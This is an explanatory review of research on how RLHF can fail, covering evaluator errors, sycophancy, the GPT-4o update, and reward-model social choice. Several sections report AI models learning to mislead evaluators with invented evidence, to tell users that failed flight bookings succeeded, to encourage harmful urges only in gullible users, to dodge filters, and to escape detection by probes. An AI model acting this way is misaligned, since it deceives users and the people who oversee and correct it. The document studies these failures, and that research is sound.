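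Lang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by modelling what evaluators can see. They tested this with simulated evaluators in four small cases. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the remaining case, the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine what the evaluator wanted, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. The method also requires knowing those beliefs, which vary from person to person.

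The label "tractable" fits cases where someone can show the evaluator the missing information, as OpenAI did with its white lines. If nobody can, or the evaluator has no time to look at it, better statistical analysis of the same comparisons may not recover that information.

### Errors that people miss with everything in front of them

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave labellers at OpenAI a text and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list every fault in the summary. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Labellers had no time limit and were asked to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time.

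Some of the summaries contained a hard-to-detect flaw that a person had planted. Labellers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time. Casper and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that people miss over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, but the 27% figure comes from summaries written by people who were trying to mislead. The figure also doesn't measure difficulty alone, because the instructions told labellers to read only as much of the text as they needed, and some may have stopped too early.

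Comparisons can also favor a plain answer over a better one whose merit most evaluators miss. Casper and colleagues imagine one type of answer that evaluators always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit and at 0 otherwise. The second type averages 4, but the first wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those choices would score the first higher.

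### Why the errors do not average out

Random mistakes do limited damage. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and labellers press the wrong button 10% of the time, A wins 74% of recorded comparisons. The reward model will underestimate the gap, but it will still rank A first, and more data will make the ranking more certain.

Mistakes that depend on some feature of the answer are different, because training can produce more of that feature. If one of two equally good answers contains a plausible invented statistic that wins it 52.5% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score advantage of 0.1. A researcher would need about 1,600 such comparisons to be reasonably sure that the advantage was real. But the ideal result of RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an advantage of 0.1 raises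 the answer's probability relative to the other's by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Actual training stops well short of that ideal, but it moves in the same direction, and neither more labels nor more training removes the advantage.

A policy can learn to exploit an evaluator's weaknesses without intending to deceive. It generates many answers, those that happen to exploit a weakness receive higher scores, and the update makes similar answers more likely.

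Some evidence suggests that evaluators' inconsistency is systematic. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent evaluators from two sets of ratings, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts would flip by chance whenever a panel shrinks, but Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the inconsistency tended in a particular direction.

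### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the model's choice and argument. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

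For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
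|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly any more correct, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. The evaluators did not try less hard after RLHF, and the programmers among them spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The model that answered reading questions argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models misled people far less often.

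The study became a standard citation for the danger, but its training set-up had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model received them. In about 87% of cases, the shortened passage lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not recognise a correct answer, persuasiveness was the main thing left to improve. For programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

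Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas the original study had found no gain. When they kept the newer language model but again shortened its passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They had the computing budget for only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, since real evaluators cannot check long documents. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the passages from the reward model, but it does not explain why the policy, which had to answer questions about the passages, was not given them in full.

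The human results are still informative. Paid evaluators who had the whole passage accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that RLHF had made more convincing. But they had only three minutes for a text that takes about fifteen minutes to read, so the task tested how people cope with missing information at least as much as with difficulty. The experiment shows that people are easy to mislead under these conditions and that RLHF will exploit this when the model can't answer correctly. It doesn't show much about how often this happens in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim and say this has already happened in products trained on users' own ratings. Those cases mostly involve sycophancy, the subject of the next section.

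### Can AI systems help people judge?

The main reply to these concerns is that evaluators need not work alone. Checking a reported bug is easier than finding it, so a model that points out possible faults could let people supervise work that they could not assess unaided. Researchers call the general aim scalable oversight. In an early version built by Saunders and colleagues, labellers who saw eight criticisms written by a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers without them. On summaries written by a model, this help raised the share in which labellers found something to criticise from 54% to 78%. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without.

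Even so, the assisted labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The labellers' own criticisms were more helpful than the model's, and larger models were not clearly better at describing the faults they could detect. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help people compare two answers, which is the task people do in RLHF, but found it harder to work with and switched to fault-finding.

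OpenAI developed the idea further with CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues reported that evaluators preferred its criticisms to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors, and that it caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also flagged bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and flagged fewer false ones. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, partly on code into which people had inserted bugs. Evaluators could check its criticisms against those known bugs, but otherwise its training depended on the same kind of human judgement it is meant to improve.

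In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this on the same collection of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, with judges who could not read the passage. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% accurate without it. The debaters could read and quote the text, so the gain came largely from information that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using weaker language models as judges, found that on questions of this kind judges did better with debate than when answering alone, but that results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information. Debate may therefore help more when judges lack information than when the task is beyond their abilities.

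Results from 2025 and 2026 support combining people and models, though mostly for labelling. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a procedure that combined a language model, human curation and retrieved examples matched 84% to 93% of the verified labels, while people alone matched 76% to 81%. In 2026, experts also disagreed about the texts that language models disagreed about, so a company could use disagreement among models to decide which texts to give its experts.

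That signal fails when the models share a mistake. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, well above the rate for people, and agreement that high may reflect similar training as much as sound judgement. Probes that read a model's internal activity have a related weakness. A probe that had detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own RLHF-trained model. The faults in their set-up may partly explain this, because a model that never saw the whole problem may have had no internal sign that its answer was wrong. A critic with the same gap in its knowledge would also have no error to report to the evaluator.

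## Is an answer that people approve of the answer they intended or needed?

Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes records only which answer looked better at the time of comparison. RLHF uses that record as a proxy for what the user asked for, what the user meant, and what will benefit the user.

A shopper asks a store's chatbot which of three televisions to buy for watching films in 8K, a very sharp picture format that none of them supports. The literal request is for the name of a television, but the shopper means one that shows 8K, or a warning if the shop has none. Because the shopper cannot see the specifications, the chatbot would earn the best immediate rating by recommending the cheapest set and falsely saying that it supports 8K, although the most useful advice would be to buy nothing.

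For most requests, such as one for a command to unzip a file, the answer people ask for is also the one they intend, approve of and benefit from. This is presumably one reason RLHF improves chatbots as much as it does. When the four differ, each has drawbacks as a training target. A chatbot that took requests literally would be tiresome, and one that served only people's later benefit would have to overrule them. Approval at the moment of rating is the least justified target of the four, but developers train on it because it is the easiest to collect.

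### Rating advice before and after it fails

The shopper is a simplified version of a test case in which a chatbot trained with RLHF said that two televisions supported 8K when neither did. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain the false assurance as a problem of forecasting. People who rate advice before acting on it have to guess how things will turn out, and the advice itself shapes the guess. If U is the benefit to the user, then roughly

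rating now = average of U over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

rating in hindsight = average of U over the outcomes that actually follow

In the shopping experiments, U is −1 if the shopper buys something that lacks the required feature and 0 if they buy nothing. If the purchase has the feature, U is the lowest price of any option that has it, divided by the price paid. After the false assurance, the shopper therefore expects a U of 1 but gets −1, while after the honest answer they expect and get 0. Shoppers rate the false assurance above the honest answer at the end of the conversation, but below it after delivery.

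Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger language model played the customers and rated the advice. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose but real benefit fell, dropping below zero in the shopping task. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a model to simulate what the customer does next and the outcome, then shows that outcome to the evaluator before it compares responses. The chatbot gets no reward for overselling because the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it.

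They then recruited 200 people online to shop with one chatbot or the other across ten scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same ratings right after the conversation, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to pick the better one.

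Most real cases would give less clear results. Here, a language model supplied the training comparisons, and a television either supports 8K or does not. The consequences of career or medical advice may take years to appear, and a simulator that predicted them wrongly would pass its errors on to the chatbot.

### Knowing the truth and not reporting it

A chatbot might make false claims because training has muddled its knowledge, or because it no longer reports what it knows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to tell these apart in the models they had trained on immediate ratings. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter differs from a liar in not caring whether a statement is true. Across 3,600 shopping scenarios, they varied what the chatbot knew about the feature that the customer wanted, and counted how often it claimed that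 the cheapest product had it:

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and read off the probability p that it gave to a statement being true. If y is 1 when the model tells the customer that the statement is true and 0 when it says the opposite, their index is

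BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 0 for both an honest model and a consistent liar, because what they say depends on what they believe, and near 1 for a model that is indifferent to the truth. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. According to Liang and colleagues, the models had mostly not become confused about the products, but their claims depended less on their own estimates.

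RLHF also made paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, more harmful to customers. With other faults held equal, paltering lowered U by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after.

These models were rewarded only for satisfying customers who could not check anything, which are harsher conditions than those of commercial training. On two broader tests, one of general assistants and one of political questions, the same kinds of misleading language rose by only about 4 to 10 points. Human judges labelling these faults agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so the broader figures are less reliable than those in the table.

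### When users do the rating

Users reveal a good deal about themselves before rating a chatbot's reply, unlike most paid evaluators, and their ratings cost the company nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can learn from such ratings. They started with a safety-trained Llama model and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by a language model.

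In one setting, the chatbot tried to book flights with a tool that always failed, but users could not see the failure. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft, and rated encouragement highly. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

A model can be expected to learn to please users who reward bad advice. In the more worrying experiment, only 2% of the users in the second setting were gullible, and the rest reacted sensibly. The chatbot learned to identify the gullible users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, because those tests included few such users.

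The obvious safeguards did poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter did not catch.

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they acknowledge that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. The share of people who would reward a chatbot for endorsing a harmful urge is a guess, though 2% does not seem too high.

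### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

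The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had approved of it, a decision the company later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is close to what Liang and colleagues recommend.

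This is OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own mistake. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed. The account also partly supports training on rewards, since another reward had kept the behaviour down until then.

### How strongly do people's choices favour agreement?

The standard evidence that comparisons by paid evaluators have the same bias comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They first showed that sycophancy was common in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users replied that an answer didn't seem right and asked if the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama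 2.

They then looked for the cause in Anthropic's comparison data. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

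In a further test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects polish, because the endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction gave reasons, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

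*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that sycophancy is built into any training on positive preferences, and that no amount of preference data can remove it. It argues that a choice between two answers leaves out most of what a person values but still captures agreement, a surface sign of quality.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested the premise in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy, so they had a language model judge both the user's claim and how far each answer endorsed it. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

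| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is right. When a claim is invalid, whether people prefer agreement or disagreement depends on who is choosing and what they think they are choosing for. This counts against the claim that the bias is inherent in comparisons and so present in all such data. Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is still large, though, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the data but did not train a model on it, and a weak preference can have strong effects once training starts.

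### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that a share p of the model's answers before RLHF agree with it. Recall that ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). If M₁ is the average of that multiplier over the agreeing answers and M₀ its average over the correcting ones, then

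share agreeing after RLHF = p M₁ / (p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀)

Agreement grows exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. Because the multiplier is exponential, a few very high scores can make M₁ larger even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose β is 1, every correction scores 1, and agreeing answers score 0, except for one in twenty that is charming enough to score 5. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.25, but M₀ is about 2.7 and M₁ about 8.4. If 20% of answers agreed with the falsehood before RLHF, about 43% agree afterwards. If only 1% agreed before, training has little to amplify, and about 3% agree afterwards.

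With weak training, the average scores determine whether a model shifts toward agreement or correction. These scores depend on which answer people choose more often and on how lopsided the split is. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the fitted scores favour correction on average, because the lopsided result in the tenth pairing outweighs the narrower ones in the other nine.

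Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimisation therefore favours the truth on most prompts, which is evidence against the view that preference training must produce sycophancy, but it favours agreeing with the mistake on a large minority.

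The formula also gives a remedy, which is to subtract β log(M₁ / M₀) from the score of every agreeing answer. In the example, this subtracts about 1.1 points and returns agreement to its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other correction with this effect changes the rest of the model's behaviour less, but they have not trained a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that a cruder penalty on agreement reduces sycophancy when a system picks the best of many answers. Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, including tacit agreement, and the exact version also needs to know when the user is wrong. Training against an unreliable detector would give the model an incentive to exploit the detector's errors.

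### Agreement that RLHF did not create

The penalty would still leave 20% of answers endorsing a falsehood, because the pretrained model already endorsed one that often. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. An earlier study by Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Other researchers reported almost no sycophancy in pretrained models.

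Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement to measurement. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pretraining to release. For each question, they measured how far the model's own answer led the alternative and how much a user's suggestion reduced that lead. The answer changes only if the reduction exceeds the lead. After later training, the lead is much larger, so answers can change less often even though a suggestion reduces the lead by just as much.

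Taking into account how firmly a model holds its answer helps distinguish two behaviours. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt. Every pretrained model already does this, and gives more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. This may be a reasonable use of evidence, since a pretrained model was trained on a lot of text in which people who say "the answer is B" are right. The second is giving up a correct answer when the user merely objects. Pretrained models mostly keep their answer, but every later version drops it more often than the pretrained model it was built from. On questions where they held the answer loosely, released models abandoned it more than half the time.

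Even this does not show that preference training in particular is the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised fine-tuning gave way most and preference training reduced the tendency, but in OLMo 2 the tendency grew at every stage of training. The models were small, and Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter each model chose, so the results might differ if the models reasoned at greater length.

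Some sycophancy also arises in use, with no training involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often 14 assistants wrongly agreed with users, with and without a short profile of the user before the question. Adding the profile raised the rate in all 14, by about 7 percentage points on average. Without it, the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% on the same questions. This wide range among commercial assistants suggests that developers can greatly reduce this kind of sycophancy, at least where they can measure it.

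### Would better instructions to evaluators help?

If approval is a poor target, a company could ask evaluators to judge answers by other criteria, usually Anthropic's three: helpful, honest and harmless. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) and its journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that these criteria are inadequate for this purpose.

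Their first complaint is that the criteria are vague. Anthropic's researchers admitted that they were "at least somewhat subjective" and wrote that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how it defines alignment. Later work used the same criteria but mostly omitted this warning. Leaving crowdworkers to interpret the criteria, as Anthropic did in 2022, gives an ethical decision to people who may know nothing about the research on harms from language models. Evaluators' own habits also affect their ratings. In one experiment that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite, people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

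The individual criteria have further problems. In practice, "harmless" means "less harmful than the other answer", even if both are harmful. An honest assistant should express the right amount of doubt, but a model that writes "I'm not sure" may be producing a likely phrase rather than reporting its own state. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, because an assistant that helped with everything would help with crimes, and one that avoided all risk would refuse innocent requests. Anthropic responded by having the model explain its refusals, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that an explained refusal counts as help.

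Some of these criticisms are more damaging than others. A comparison between two bad answers still gives training a direction, and the better answer need not be the final product. The index in *Machine Bullshit* relies on internal probabilities that track the facts, so a model may have accurate information that it does not reliably report. The conflict between honesty and helpfulness also depends on when users rate helpfulness. Shoppers rated the truthful chatbot about the same as the other at first, but far higher once they knew the outcome.

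The complaint about vagueness holds up best, and it applies to models as well as crowdworkers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for attractive values without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each of 20 sets of criteria that they expected to cause trouble. Every time, the model wrongly agreed with users more often than one trained on the opposite value, by 3 points on average. Training on randomly chosen values increased wrongful agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. These results suggest that grading answers for a virtue named in only a word or two can end up rewarding agreement.

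### Standards instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment, whereas the criticisms so far could be read as a call for better preferences, collected later, from better-informed people, about better-defined qualities. The usual view, which they call "preferentist", holds that preferences adequately represent human values, that rational people act to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that an AI system is aligned when it matches the preferences of one or more people.

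Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out the content of values. When people call advice honest or cruel, they describe it and judge it at once, but a record that they ranked it second preserves neither the description nor the reason for the ranking. Some values may also have no common scale on which to rank them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires only that preferences be consistent, so it does not rule out preferences that are ill-informed or vicious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent must obey the theory.

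*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of with preferences. It argues that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on these standards, which could then differ between systems.

A good sales assistant does not tell a customer that a television has a feature it lacks, even if the customer would be pleased to hear it. We can judge the sales assistant by this standard without predicting whether the customer will later regret the purchase, and without a theory of what the customer really prefers. The standard also avoids some of the paternalism of training on long-term benefit, because a good sales assistant states the facts and still lets the customer buy the television.

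Someone still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and the judge may well be a person comparing two answers. Much of RLHF could stay the same if evaluators were asked a different question, so the proposal changes the usual account of what the method measures more than it changes the method itself. Negotiating the standards is the harder problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected people to agree on them, whereas the large companies wrote their published standards themselves.

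A written standard also has no effect unless training and release depend on it. In April 2025, OpenAI's public Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that could have blocked the GPT-4o update checked for it. When testers' doubts conflicted with users' approval, OpenAI relied on the approval and released the update.

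## Can a single reward function represent what people want?

Even if every evaluator were careful, well informed and honest about what would serve the user, RLHF would still have to turn their choices into one number per answer. Assuming the wrong form for human preferences is called misspecification, and more data does not correct it. Casper and colleagues describe the usual approach as "doubly-misspecified", because a single score may not capture one person's values and captures a whole society's even less well.

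### One person's hidden score

The Bradley–Terry model treats a person's choices as noisy readings of a hidden score attached to each answer. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that lends this idea some support. It shows that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in a few specific ways acts as if maximising the average of a numerical utility. Lambert and colleagues accept that the theorem lets designers write utility functions in principle, but doubt that its conditions hold for people labelling data. How a screen displays the options influences which one people choose. A labeller's taste may also shift over a long series of examples, although training treats the judgements as independent.

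Context causes a similar problem. A nurse might want one-line answers on shift and full explanations when studying. If half of her comparisons come from each setting, short and long answers each win half the time, and the reward model gives them equal scores. Those scores would fit someone who doesn't care about length, but she cares about it in both settings. Putting the setting into the prompt would solve this case, but developers can do that only for the circumstances they think to record.

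Strength of preference is harder to recover, because a comparison does not record it. Recall the example in which evaluators always value answer A at 1, while they value B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit and at 0 otherwise. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the fitted scores differ by

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

although B is worth 4 on average. If B were worth 1,000 whenever evaluators noticed its merit, the difference would still be 0.41. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons favour answers with a high median value over answers with a high average.

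A cleverer formula would not fix this. Suppose that B is worth only 2 when evaluators notice its merit. Its average falls to 0.8, below A's, yet the evaluators make the same choices as before. Anyone who sees only the choices cannot tell which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in general, no method can always rank answers by their average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also prove that the ranking is correct if each answer's value varies around its average independently and in the same pattern, as it might if the only problem were ordinary carelessness. The example doesn't meet this condition because A's value never varies and B's varies a great deal.

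Choices between gambles would reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Someone who values B at 10, A at 1 and getting neither at 0 would give up a guaranteed A for any chance of B above 10%. RLHF evaluators do not face such choices. They could give numerical ratings, which carry more information than comparisons, but Casper and colleagues note that people find ratings harder to give, use the numbers differently from one another and are swayed by the order of examples. A slider that shows how strongly someone prefers one answer is a compromise, but developers then have to model how each person uses it.

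### How pooled choices become a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the nurse's setting or, once a company has pooled everyone's choices, the evaluator's identity. The same analysis therefore covers both one person whose choices vary and a population whose members disagree.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices amounts to holding a particular kind of election. When the loss is at its minimum, every answer a satisfies

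sum over rivals b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over rivals b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for answer a if it is compared once with each other answer, and the right side is the average number it actually gets. The left side increases with r(a), so answers with more wins get higher scores. Voting theorists call ranking by total wins the Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any scores, and comparisons spread evenly across all pairs.

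The Borda count can produce surprising winners. If three of five evaluators rank answer A first, B second and C last, and the other two rank B first, A second and C last, then A wins. But if the two who favour B pretend to like A least, B wins.

| Answer | Average share of comparisons won, all honest | Average share won, two evaluators misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
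| C | 0% | 20% |

After the misreporting, B's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's, even though A still beats both B and C by three votes to two. That makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the Borda count's failure to guarantee that such an option wins among the known defects that RLHF inherits. Casper and colleagues are therefore only roughly right that "the majority wins" when preferences differ. If the two evaluators sincerely disliked A, some people would defend B's higher score, because nobody ranks B last.

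The incentive to misreport is a theoretical result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not observe anyone acting on it. Paid contractors who cannot see each other's choices have little reason to misreport, though an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have more.

The example also shows that the result depends on which answers people compare. Without C, A would have won. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF the model writes the answers, and they change during training.

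Siththaranjan and colleagues show how a minority can lose out, using a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 10 points to the other 20%. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so its score is 1.39 below the score for leaving it out. Weighting preferences by strength would reverse the outcome, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The simplest solution here is for the chatbot to ask about family income.

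### When majorities go round in a circle

Some patterns of disagreement have no winner at all. Suppose that three evaluators rank three answers as follows:

| Evaluator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three evaluators is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, by two votes to one each time. To match a two-thirds preference, the Bradley–Terry model needs a score difference of log 2, about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

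If the three answers get equal scores, ideal RLHF would leave them as likely as they were before, which is a reasonable response to a three-way tie. But a real reward model will not produce exactly equal scores. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, an accidental difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 12.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank a set of answers the way the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, and conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

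The second proof depends on its model of evaluators. In the simplest version, each evaluator picks a ranking at random, with every order equally likely. In the more general version, each answer i has a weight λᵢ within a fixed range, and evaluators build their rankings by drawing answers one at a time, with higher-weight answers more likely to be drawn first. The chance that a random evaluator prefers i to j is then λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. A reward model could therefore describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel is a random sample, and with enough answers of similar quality, some three of them will form a cycle by chance. This is a good reason to distrust majority votes by small panels, but it is weak evidence that people's values are cyclic. One cycle among a thousand answers would also leave most of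 the ranking intact.

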